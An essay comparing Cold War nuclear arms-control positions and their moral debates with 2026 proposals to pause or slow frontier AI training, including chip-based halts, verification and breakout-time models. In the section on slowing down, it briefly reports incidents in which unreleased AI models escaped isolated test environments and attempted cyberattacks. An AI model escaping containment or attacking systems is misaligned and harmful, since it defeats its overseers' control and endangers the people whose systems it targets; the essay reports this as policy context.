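The promises of 1991 and 1992 were political declarations. The two governments did not agree on inspections or a common list of weapons, and neither asked its legislature for approval. The promises still produced results quickly. By the middle of 1992 the United States had brought home its ground-launched nuclear weapons from Europe and South Korea, and Russia had collected the Soviet short-range warheads from the other former republics, which had been Bush's most urgent aim. Outside estimates put the Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 at well over 10,000, and recent estimates put Russia's at between 1,000 and 2,000.

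In 2004 American officials complained that Russia hadn't fulfilled all its promises about ground forces. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the promises had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Because Russia had never published its numbers, the Americans couldn't prove how many warheads it had kept. Russia has since introduced new short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and in 2023 Putin announced that he was stationing short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, where the last Soviet ones had been withdrawn in 1992. The United States has also begun to reverse its own cuts. In late 2023 Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, from which Bush had removed such missiles.

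Some critics think the promises were harmful even while both sides kept them. Matthew Costlow, in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2025), argues that arms control damaged extended deterrence through the withdrawals. South Korea is the best example for this view. American nuclear weapons left the country in 1991, North and South Korea agreed that winter to keep the peninsula free of them, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. But North Korea had begun its nuclear programme before the American weapons left, and some NATO members had wanted the weapons in Europe withdrawn.

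A treaty might not have lasted any longer. The INF Treaty had inspections and precise definitions, and it still collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. But the Americans could at least point to the clause that Russia had broken, and the treaty required six months' notice before either side left. The two governments couldn't agree on whether the 1991 promises created any obligations at all.

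The measures that lasted best were those that physically destroyed weapons or were easy to check. Neither country has rebuilt the thousands of warheads it dismantled, and neither has announced a nuclear test explosion since 1992, though no test ban covering underground explosions is in force between them. Earthquake sensors would probably detect a sizeable test within minutes. Nobody outside Russia can count the warheads in its storage bunkers, and the two governments came to dispute the promises about those warheads.

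## Is stopping halfway morally defensible?

Strategists judged the middle positions mainly by whether they would prevent a war. Religious leaders and philosophers also asked whether a country may threaten a nuclear attack at all and, if not, whether threatening a smaller one is any better. The US National Conference of Catholic Bishops gave the best-known answer in *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter approved by 238 votes to 9 in May 1983, the same week the House of Representatives passed its freeze resolution. The bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only under certain conditions, which led them towards all three middle positions.

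### The bishops' conditions

The bishops reasoned from just-war teaching, the Catholic rules about when and how a country may fight. One forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and another forbids attacks that do far more harm than a legitimate defence could justify. They concluded that nobody may ever fire nuclear weapons at cities, even after an enemy has destroyed American cities. They doubted that attacking military targets would be much better, since they had learned that the American war plan listed 60 such targets in Moscow alone.

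The US Catholic bishops didn't ask the United States to disarm alone. Pope John Paul II had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be acceptable as a step towards disarmament, and the bishops gave it a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They held that nuclear weapons could exist only to prevent others from using theirs. The United States needed only enough weapons to deter, so "the quest for nuclear superiority must be rejected". Deterrence also had to be a step towards "progressive disarmament".

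The bishops opposed starting a nuclear war "on however restricted a scale" because they thought nobody could be confident of stopping it. They urged NATO to move quickly towards no-first-use, but accepted that it would first need better conventional defences. They gave no number for a sufficient arsenal, but they opposed weapons that were easy to destroy and could destroy the other side's missiles, a description that fitted the MX in its existing silos. They recommended "immediate, bilateral, verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production, and deployment" of new systems. A late draft had said "curb", but the bishops restored "halt" at their final meeting. They denied endorsing any particular political initiative, although the wording is very close to Forsberg's.

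The bishops distinguished binding moral rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, from practical judgments on which people of good will could differ, such as their view of no-first-use. A Catholic could therefore accept all their moral rules and still reject the freeze.

The US Catholic bishops' 1983 letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, left a serious gap. The bishops said that a country must not intend to kill innocent people, even to deter nuclear war, but they also feared that aiming only at enemy weapons would make war more likely. That makes it hard to say what the remaining weapons should be aimed at. The bishops asked, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" but did not answer directly.

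### Why a smaller threat might be just as wrong

Three Catholic philosophers, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, thought that the bishops had accepted something nobody may accept. Grisez (1982) located the wrong in the intention to kill, and not in the weapons themselves. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, argued at length for a conclusion that Grisez had reached in 1970. Their argument is roughly this:

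1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally.
2. If an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it, even on a condition that one hopes will never arise.
3. The Western deterrent includes a real intention to kill civilians, at least as a final retaliation.
4. Keeping the deterrent is therefore wrong, and no good purpose can excuse it.

If this is right, all three middle positions fail. Crews would still stand ready to destroy the same cities after a freeze. A country that renounced first use would still intend to destroy them in retaliation. A minimum deterrent would need fewer warheads, but some of its supporters choose the number by counting the cities it would destroy. Cutting an arsenal from 3,000 warheads to 300 may reduce the number of people a government is prepared to kill, but it doesn't remove the intention to kill.

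The three philosophers also denied that a government could keep the deterrent while it negotiated. Grisez had argued in an earlier lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, that nothing the Soviet Union might do could justify keeping it, and that everyone who shared the intention should immediately help dismantle the weapons. The three also thought that bluffing would not solve the problem, because even if a president privately decided never to fire, the officers who would carry out his order would still have to be ready to obey it.

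They knew this might have terrible consequences. According to The New York Review of Books, they believed morality also required the West to oppose the Soviet Union. A hostile review, Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, noted that they accepted deterrence had helped prevent war. They still gave priority to the ban on killing innocents.

Many philosophers reject the second step, that it is wrong to intend whatever it would be wrong to do. Kavka (1987) observed in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that intending to retaliate may prevent a great wrong without harming anyone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy will launch an attack that would kill 10 million people, and that a threat to retaliate reduces the chance to 1 per cent. If retaliation would kill another 50 million, the threat lowers expected deaths from 1 million to 600,000. Someone who cares only about consequences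 should make the threat, although carrying it out would be a massacre. If the threat reduced the chance of attack only to 2 per cent, expected deaths would rise to 1.2 million and the consequences would no longer justify it.

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who also thought deterrence wrong, rejected this argument against it in *Deterrence and Deontology*. The theologian James Turner Johnson challenged its first step. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, he reviewed the 1987 book and called its argument compelling within its own framework but wrong. He thought the authors had confused the protection of civilians in war, which developed historically and partly for prudential reasons, with an absolute commandment against killing the innocent.

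The third step, about what deterrence requires, matters most for the middle positions. If a country can deter an attack without intending to kill civilians, it can accept the ban on killing the innocent and still keep some weapons.

### Why restraint might be the greater wrong

Other critics thought that the bishops had asked for too much restraint. In 1983 a group of Catholic clergy and lay people argued in their own letter, Crisis Magazine's *Peace in the World Today*, that there is a duty to prevent "not only nuclear war but all war". If the threat to use nuclear weapons first prevents a conventional invasion, giving it up could lead to millions of deaths. Mertes and Leber had warned the bishops about the same danger. The letter's signatories also feared that a country with superior nuclear forces could intimidate others without firing a weapon, so a government that let itself fall behind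 might be failing to protect its people's freedom.

The moral case for stopping halfway depends on how much more likely restraint would make a war and how destructive that war would be. If cutting both arsenals reduced the deaths in an all-out war from 300 million to 100 million, war could become up to three times as likely without raising expected deaths. Supporters of large forces seldom show that cuts would increase the risk of war by that much. This calculation supports a no-first-use promise less than it supports a smaller arsenal, because the promise removes no weapons and might make a conventional war more likely.

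Critics also object on moral grounds that a small force leaves a president with only cities to attack. The National Interest's *The Fallacy of Finite Deterrence* (2023) criticised advocates of small arsenals for relying on one fixed threat of industrial ruin, whatever the enemy or the political situation. In a 1983 reply to the bishops, Albert Wohlstetter, an early critic of minimum deterrence, attacked reliance on the bombing of innocents. He wanted more accurate weapons that could destroy military targets and kill fewer civilians.

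This is a strong objection to a force designed only to kill people in cities. But accurate weapons spare civilians much less when the targets are in Moscow, and they give the enemy a reason to fire early. A small force also doesn't have to aim at cities, as the philosopher David Lewis showed.

### Three ways to defend a middle

In *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, Lewis (1986) thought that people were choosing between two bad combinations of arsenal and war plan. Supporters of mutual assured destruction (MAD) wanted a fairly small force but planned to use it on cities. "Nuclear use theorists" (NUTS) planned to attack enemy forces but wanted enough weapons to do so effectively, which encouraged both sides to strike early and to keep building. Lewis proposed "finite counterforce", which meant keeping the arsenal small and, if deterrence failed, attacking only the enemy's remaining forces.

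Lewis's argument has three main premises. The first is Bundy's existential deterrence, which Lewis illustrated with a burglar outside the house of a man who keeps a tiger. The burglar doesn't calculate what the tiger will do, because a sensible person stays away from tigers. The second is that saving lives is worthwhile even after tens of millions have died, so a president should try to destroy enemy weapons that haven't yet been fired. The third is that a force is no more likely than a MAD force to provoke an early strike or an arms race if it is no better at destroying enemy weapons.

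The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. A force of 400 submarine warheads, which McNamara thought would be enough, could have destroyed about 36 hardened silos in 1985, if each warhead had the 9 per cent chance of success that Lieber and Press estimated. About 45 warheads as accurate as those of 2017 could destroy as many. Lewis welcomed such reductions, but if a surprise attack destroyed half of those 45 warheads, only about 22 would be left. A government that wanted more warheads to survive would exceed his limit, giving its rival reason to worry. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who favoured no-first-use, left open in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) whether accurate, low-yield weapons improve deterrence or make leaders readier to use them.

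Finnis, Boyle and Grisez could also reply that the enemy fears Lewis's small force because it could destroy cities. Lewis had already answered in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that deterrence doesn't require anyone to intend such an attack. He argued that a president under attack could never know that retaliation would be useless, because some enemy missiles might be unfired and destroying them might save what was left of the country. Commanders could therefore intend to retaliate only if it was right at the time, and that prospect would be frightening enough to deter. The United States had plans for massive attacks, but Lewis warned readers not to "infer our intentions from our plans".

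This answer works only if commanders would refuse to carry out a useless massacre. Lewis hoped and believed they would, and he said that any commander who intended one was wicked and should lose his post. But armed forces train people to carry out orders quickly, and outsiders cannot check what a president privately intends. Lewis showed that a deterrent without a murderous intention is possible, but not that the United States had such a deterrent.

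Henry Shue, another American philosopher, also compared nuclear weapons to tigers, but he distrusted attempts to tame them. *Having it both ways* (Shue 1989) compares a nuclear arsenal to a wild beast chained in the basement to frighten a rival neighbourhood. Strategists wanted to train the beast to fight only enemy tigers, which Shue called a wrong turn. In *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (1985), he mocked the idea that better weapons could make nuclear war moral. He favoured a limited deterrent instead.

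Shue thought that careful targeting would spare few civilians. Like Burke, he thought that a force able to survive an attack needed no plan to fire on warning, and he cited a proposal for tenfold cuts. This is a good case for smaller forces that don't fire on warning, but his premises make it harder to justify keeping any nuclear force. He argued that almost no Soviet civilian was responsible enough for the government's policies to deserve the risk of death, and rejected Kavka's suggestion that Soviet civilians shared some liability. If they are innocent and careful targeting would spare few of them, even a limited deterrent endangers people who have done nothing to deserve it. Shue can reply that disarming alone might endanger more people, but that is a lesser-evil argument, which Grisez rejected.

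James Sterba, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, tried to separate having nuclear weapons from threatening to use them. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) similarly distinguished possession, threats and conditional intentions. Sterba argued that a nuclear force that could survive an attack would deter one even if its owner made no threat. He thought neither a threat of nuclear retaliation nor a bluff was justified under the conditions of the 1980s, but that they might become justified if a rival could not otherwise be deterred.

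It is hard to keep the weapons usable without threatening anyone. A submarine on patrol has targets, launch procedures and a crew that practises firing. If the crew would obey an order to destroy a city, the government seems to have made an unspoken threat. If the crew would refuse, the weapons deter only as long as the enemy doesn't find out. Sterba's approach would still forbid much that governments did, including public threats and war plans aimed at cities. It would also be harder to verify than a freeze, because inspectors can't see whether a government has stopped threatening.

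### What a rival's refusal changes

A country still has some duties when a rival refuses to show restraint. Some duties hold whatever the rival does, while others depend on reciprocity. There is also a separate duty to seek an agreement.

| Kind of duty | Example | What changes if the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Holds regardless | Don't intentionally kill civilians | Nothing |
| Depends on reciprocity | Cut arsenals equally, or stop building together | The country may wait, but may not build without limit |
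| Seek agreement | Make offers that the rival could reasonably accept | The country must keep trying |

Much of the disagreement about restraint is over whether a policy is a duty regardless of what other countries do, or only if they do the same. Grisez thought that abandoning the deterrent was an unconditional duty, while the bishops, quoting Pope John XXIII, wanted countries to reduce their weapons "equally and simultaneously". But the bishops treated the ban on first use as unconditional, since they thought it was always wrong to start a nuclear war.

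The case for reciprocity is strongest where restraint would leave a country exposed. Gauthier, a philosopher of rational choice, described disarmament as a Prisoner's Dilemma and stressed the danger of disarming alone in the mistaken belief that the other side will follow. This danger is smaller for a modest step like the one Osgood proposed, so a rival's refusal to reciprocate excuses a country from large sacrifices more easily than from small ones.

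A rival's refusal to stop also justifies less building than governments often claim. If a country already has enough weapons that would survive an attack, a new enemy missile doesn't automatically give it a reason to build another. It has a better reason if the new missiles threaten the survival of its own forces. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, pointed out that even a country interested only in defence might keep developing weapons for fear that its rival would gain a first-strike ability. That fear can be reasonable, but it is a better reason to hide or protect weapons than to seek a first-strike ability of one's own.

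The duty to seek agreement is also partly legal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that there is an obligation to conclude such negotiations. Good faith is hard to judge from outside, because a government can propose cuts that fall almost entirely on its rival, as Reagan's first proposal for land-based warheads did, and then blame the rival for refusing. A better test is whether a government would accept its own proposal if the positions were reversed.

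### Hardin and Lackey

The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought that waiting for the other side could be the wrong choice even if a mutual agreement would be better. He compared the expected consequences of unilateral nuclear disarmament with those of seeking victory or maintaining détente, and concluded that disarming was best. In a later argument for unilateral disarmament (1986), McMahan defended a similar principle, that it can be right to make a bad outcome more likely to make a much worse one less likely, as long as the increase isn't too large.

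Suppose continued deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills 300 million people, while unilateral disarmament carries a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills 20 million. Expected deaths are 6 million under deterrence and 2 million under disarmament. Disarmament makes an attack five times as likely, but expected deaths are lower because the victim can't retaliate and the war is smaller.

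The result depends heavily on the guesses. If disarmament also brought a 30 per cent chance of Soviet domination, and domination was as bad as 15 million deaths, its expected harm would rise to the equivalent of 6.5 million deaths, and deterrence would be slightly better. Nobody had reliable estimates of these probabilities, and people disagreed about how bad domination would be.

Hardin replied in "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament" (1983) that mutual disarmament was preferable. If both sides gave up their weapons, neither could attack or intimidate the other with them, so the benefits would not depend on the rival's goodwill in the same way. He was right that comparing only deterrence and unilateral disarmament leaves out the option most people would like best.

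Lackey (1983), in *Disarmament Revisited*, answered both Hardin and Kavka. He compares policies that a government can choose on its own, and mutual disarmament isn't one of them, because a government can only offer it. In the example, suppose that mutual disarmament would reduce expected deaths to 500,000, and that a government that holds out for it and fails is left with deterrence. Holding out then does better than disarming alone only if the chance of agreement is above about 73 per cent. With the less favourable estimate of Soviet domination, holding out is better whatever that chance is.

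Hardin's preference therefore supports the duty to seek agreement, but by itself it doesn't show that a country should keep its weapons while it waits. Lackey's case for unilateral disarmament depends on estimates that his opponents had good reason to dispute. Neither argument rules out going part of the way. A government that can't get an agreement can still reduce the damage a war would do, as long as it keeps weapons that can survive an attack.

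In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey also made an argument against deterrence that doesn't rely only on total consequences, objecting to the risk of death it imposes on innocent people. This objection is more favorable to the middle positions than the one about intentions, because risk comes in degrees, while an intention to kill civilians is either present or absent. A country that cuts its arsenal and takes its missiles off alert therefore does less wrong, even if it doesn't disarm.

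### How long an interim can last

If a halfway position is acceptable only as a step towards something better, its defenders have to say what happens when the next step never comes. The USCCB's *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (1993) restated the U.S. Catholic bishops' conditions for accepting deterrence and reported that Catholics now disagreed about them. Some thought that large cuts in nuclear weapons showed that the conditions were still being met, while others thought that Catholics should stop accepting deterrence because the nuclear states were unwilling to give up their weapons. Seventy-five U.S. Catholic bishops argued in 1998 that the United States was treating deterrence as a permanent policy and that Catholics could no longer condone it.

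The 1983 letter set no deadline and did not specify who would decide that the conditions had failed. A government could therefore point to its rival's refusal year after year and still claim to be on the way to disarmament. A fixed review date would have made that claim easier to test, but would also have given a rival an incentive to wait. In 2017 Pope Francis went further than the American bishops, condemning the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them.

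## Is a pause or slowdown in AI development a kind of freeze?

A handful of American and Chinese companies make most frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Training one means running enormous amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips for months. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Most proposals to restrain AI would limit training but not inference.

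In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The companies did not pause. By 2026 people were using "pause" and "slowdown" for three different proposals. Under a mutual halt, all the leading countries would stop training new frontier models. A reciprocal conditional pause is a promise to stop if rivals also stop. Slowed scaling, which supporters call pacing, would let development continue, but more slowly than it otherwise would.

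| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | Maintenance of existing weapons | Both superpowers |
| SALT ceilings | Launchers above an agreed number | Better weapons within the limit | Both superpowers |
| Mutual AI halt | Training of new frontier models | Use of existing models | At least the United States and China |
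| Reciprocal conditional pause | The same, once rivals stop | Everything until then | Each company or country promises separately |
| Slowed scaling | Nothing completely | New models, arriving later | One government could impose it alone |

### A halt built into the chips

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a mutual halt that would work through hardware, which they call a "hardwired pause". William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus, and three of the group described it in the Indian newspaper Mint. Governments would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. The factories would instead make inference-only chips, which could run existing models efficiently but would be of no practical use for training new ones. Some of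 these chips might have a single approved model built permanently into their circuits. Owners would retire older chips as the new ones came into service. The researchers think the pause could last ten years or more.

Forsberg included production in her freeze to prevent stockpiling, and the same reasoning applies to chips. A country that promised only not to train models could buy a million chips and start a huge training run on the day the agreement ended. She also distinguished maintaining a weapon from modernising it, which is similar to distinguishing running a model from training a new one. The AI distinction may be easier to enforce, since inspectors could settle most cases from the chip's design and wouldn't have to decide whether a replacement part counted as an improvement.

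But the hardwired pause is looser than a freeze, which would have fixed the number of weapons, because companies could still make as many inference chips as they could sell and run millions more copies of today's models. It would do little to reassure anyone who thinks those models are already dangerous in criminal hands. The pause is stricter in another way, because retiring the old chips would take away an ability both countries already have, which is more than Forsberg asked for as a first step.

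The Mint article also warns that a pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, that chip factories would need strict monitoring, and that the owners of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. The researchers suggest that scientists could still use training-capable chips for open, declared research in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

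### Promising to stop if others do

A company that stops training AI models while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff to them, so it has good reason to promise to stop only if they stop too. This is roughly an offer of a freeze. But the promise requires nothing of the company until its rivals accept, and every company can end up waiting for the others.

Suppose five companies each promise to stop if the other four stop. They all keep their word if all five stop, but also if all five continue, because the condition is never met. To get them all to stop, somebody has to set a common date and check that everyone has complied. The condition is also easier to meet if it requires fewer rivals to stop. If each of the other four has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping, all four will do so only 41 per cent of the time, but at least three will do so 82 per cent of the time. A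 company that requires only three is therefore twice as likely to get its pause, but may have to accept one rival continuing.

Governments face the same choice when they write treaties. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several never have, so thirty years later it is still not in force.

Statements by AI companies have so far led to little action of this kind. Before the US–China talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a US research group, noted that neither of two companies it quoted had begun a formal pause.

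Anthropic went a little further that November, but did not make its pause conditional on its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that the company wanted stronger safeguards before going ahead and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

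This voluntary step is closer to a moratorium than to a freeze. Like Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, it required little sacrifice and was easy to reverse. Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough, and in the same essay he asked for a federal law as "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". A law would stop all American companies at once, so none would have to wait for the others, but it wouldn't cover Chinese companies. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed a capability cap, with flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become.

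### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back an "international effort" to "deliberately pace" AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier that opposed the idea. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, link these calls to several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from isolated test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

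Slowed scaling has more in common with SALT than with the freeze. SALT let both superpowers go on improving their forces within agreed limits, and SALT II even allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. Slowed scaling would likewise allow better models but try to control how they arrive. But SALT limited the number of launchers, which a country can count on a given day. Slowed scaling limits the speed of change, and to tell whether a rival has slowed down, a country has to guess what the rival would otherwise have done.

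For this reason, proposals usually limit something countable instead, such as the computing power used to train a model. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines an agreement of this kind, in which governments would raise the limit step by step as conditions were met. Finke points out that even a limit below companies' current usage wouldn't stop progress, because they would still find better data and methods. SALT I had the same weakness, because it didn't cap warheads. Some progress within the limit is acceptable if the aim is only to slow development, but it would be a serious flaw in a halt.

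A government could require its own companies to scale more slowly without waiting for other countries, but many people think this would give China the lead. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would end it six months behind where they would have been. China is about six to seven months behind, so it would nearly catch up if it kept its current pace.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI would slow down too. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy proven methods and train on similar data. If they couldn't do this, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and copy. Each advance also needs several times more computing power than the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground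 than one might expect. The article concludes that restricting American companies' resources would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

The same article distinguishes pacing from holding back finished models for longer safety tests. Delaying release wouldn't slow the companies' progress, and it might widen the American lead by keeping the newest models out of reach. In nuclear terms, it restricts deployment but not development, which Forsberg thought was too weak. It protects the public from untested models, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a model escapes while still in development.

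### Who is ahead?

The best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A halt at existing levels would preserve that gap. Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Soviet Union rejected the American freeze offer of 1964 for the same reason. It then built up its missile force and in 1972 accepted ceilings that allowed it more launchers than the United States. If China follows that example, it will agree to stop only after it has closed much of the gap.

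Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to throttle trade, and to use that threat to bring China into a mutual deal. This resembles the argument that NATO had to deploy its own medium-range missiles before Moscow would give up the SS-20. The history of the INF Treaty only partly supports that argument. Threats to trade can also lead the other side to depend on it less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

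As with missiles and warheads, the answer depends on what people count. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead in capital and computing power, and China ahead in freely available models, electricity generation and the use of AI in industry and government. A pause on training would favour the country that is better at using the models it already has. American negotiators might therefore see a halt as a concession to China, even though it would preserve their lead in models.

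As a compromise, both sides could stop only after Chinese developers had reached the American level. This would meet Beijing's objection, as equal ceilings met Moscow's. But Bessent has said of the AI race that "We must stay ahead", and an American government that believes this would reject equal levels, just as China would reject permanent inferiority.

### Counting chips and training runs

A nuclear freeze would have been easiest to monitor for deployment and missile tests, and hardest for production. For AI, the order is nearly reversed. A training run happens indoors, with no launch to detect, but chip production depends on a few suppliers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and the Mint article reports that each machine is shipped in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss,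 for mirrors. No part of the warhead industry was controlled by so few companies outside the two superpowers.

Large training runs are also hard to hide completely. Mint estimates that a model well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheater would have to gather the chips and convince everyone that they were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

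The estimate may not hold for ten years. Suppose a secret run needs 200,000 chips today, and better methods halve the number every year. It would need 25,000 chips after three years and about 200 after ten. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but inspectors couldn't see new ideas. The Heritage Foundation similarly objected to the nuclear freeze because satellites couldn't show whether new software had made a missile more accurate. The Mint paper acknowledges that violations could become easier to hide as methods improve, and says that the length of a pause would depend partly on this.

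Existing chips are another difficulty. If the world had 10 million chips capable of training and a census missed 2 per cent of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough for the secret run in the example. American estimates of Soviet warheads were off by much more than 2 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists could argue that such errors hardly mattered because both arsenals were so large. People who worry about AI can't argue this as easily, since one hidden run might produce the most capable model in the world.

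The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a fuller system in its "Plan A". The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited facilities. Each country would also open its research to the other. This openness goes beyond anything in the SALT treaties and could expose military and commercial secrets.

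### Why breakout time shrinks

A halt to training doesn't by itself stop countries from adding computing power, which they could use to train models later. Adding it can shorten a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to gain a decisive advantage after breaking an agreement. Suppose a secret project to overtake a rival would take 12 months on the chips a country has today. If the country quadruples its computing power during the pause, and the work speeds up in proportion, the project would take three months. Its rival would then have nine fewer months to notice cheating and respond, even though neither side has cheated yet.

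The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out what this does to an agreement between a leading country and a follower. He assumes that research speeds up more slowly than computing power grows, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace, and the 12-month project would take about 6 months instead of 3. His other main assumptions are these:

- Computing power doubles every six months, including during the pause.
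- The follower is six months behind when both countries stop, and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed still.
- The follower learns mostly from the leader. Copying closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and provides 81 per cent of its progress at the start, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows.
- Both countries continue safety research while they pause.

In this model, more computing power doesn't speed up copying, so breakout time falls more slowly than in the simple example. After a year, computing power has quadrupled and breakout time is 8.6 months.

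Gan then asks whether each country would rather cheat. He gives a country 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the two-player example, except that inspectors may catch a cheat. If they do so in time, the other country starts again and both get the racing payoff. Let *q* be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay when

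3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5,

or when *q* is at least 32 per cent. With a breakout time of 12 months, inspectors need to be good enough to discover a secret project after about 31 months on average, since some discoveries come much earlier than the average. As breakout time shrinks, they have to be faster.

Faster inspection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 less 1.0) and won't spend more than that on inspections. At Gan's assumed price, spending the full 1.5 gives an average discovery time of 18 months. The third column shows average discovery times, converted from his monitoring figures.

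| Months into the pause | Breakout time (months) | Average discovery time needed (months) | Worth the cost to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when breakout time falls below 6.9 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Either a two-month delay in restarting or computing power that doubled every three months would shorten it to 10.9 months. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, it could last 25.5 months, because safer cooperation would be worth more.

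These dates are far short of the five years in Plan A or the ten years of the hardwired pause. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, and the hardwired pause is designed to stop the growth of computing power for training. His result is therefore a stronger argument against pauses that restrict training but not chips than against long pauses in general. Better methods would still shorten breakout time under a ban on chips.

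Gan's figures are illustrative. He chose the payoffs and the price of inspection, and says no evidence guides some of them. He also treats any overtaking of the frozen frontier as decisive, which may be too strict. In his simulation, a follower that secretly passes that frontier during a 36-month pause still reaches the final stage of AI development after the leader, which restarts on schedule and gets there in month 39.6. If only arriving first matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

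He may be too lenient in another respect. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but 68 per cent of attempts would go undetected. A government that insisted on no more than 10 per cent going undetected at the start would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in his example.

The threat to restart also has a credibility problem, like NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first. In the scenario that Gan uses for his physical model, a full race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning a disaster or a loss of control over AI. A leader who believed that figure would rather let the cheat go ahead than join the race, so the threat wouldn't deter anyone. It would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement would then last only until month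 10.4.

In Gan's model, if the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, its breakout time at the start is 4.4 months, and an agreement at the baseline cost can't begin. The agreement becomes possible if inspections cost half as much. The nuclear superpowers found limits easier to accept as they approached parity. For AI, parity might make China more willing to sign but leave both countries less able to trust the agreement. The difference is that second-strike forces let a superpower tolerate some cheating because it could still retaliate. Nobody has shown that a slightly less capable AI model gives a country similar protection.

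In Gan's model, slowing down alone can also increase the danger. A rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk reached a ceiling raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower, whose safety research was weaker, caught up just as the AI models became most dangerous. Limiting capability research to 5 per cent of computing power throughout, and giving 25 per cent to safety, lowered the chance to 41 per cent. Gan assumes in these figures that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other carries on to the end, the risk under the second rule is 86 per cent.

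### How a halt would end

Freeze campaigners wanted reductions to follow the halt, and few hoped the superpowers would later resume building weapons. But most supporters of an AI pause want development to resume once it is safer, so they need a rule for ending the pause. Finke examined the terms of earlier agreements, including START, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose; their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single country.

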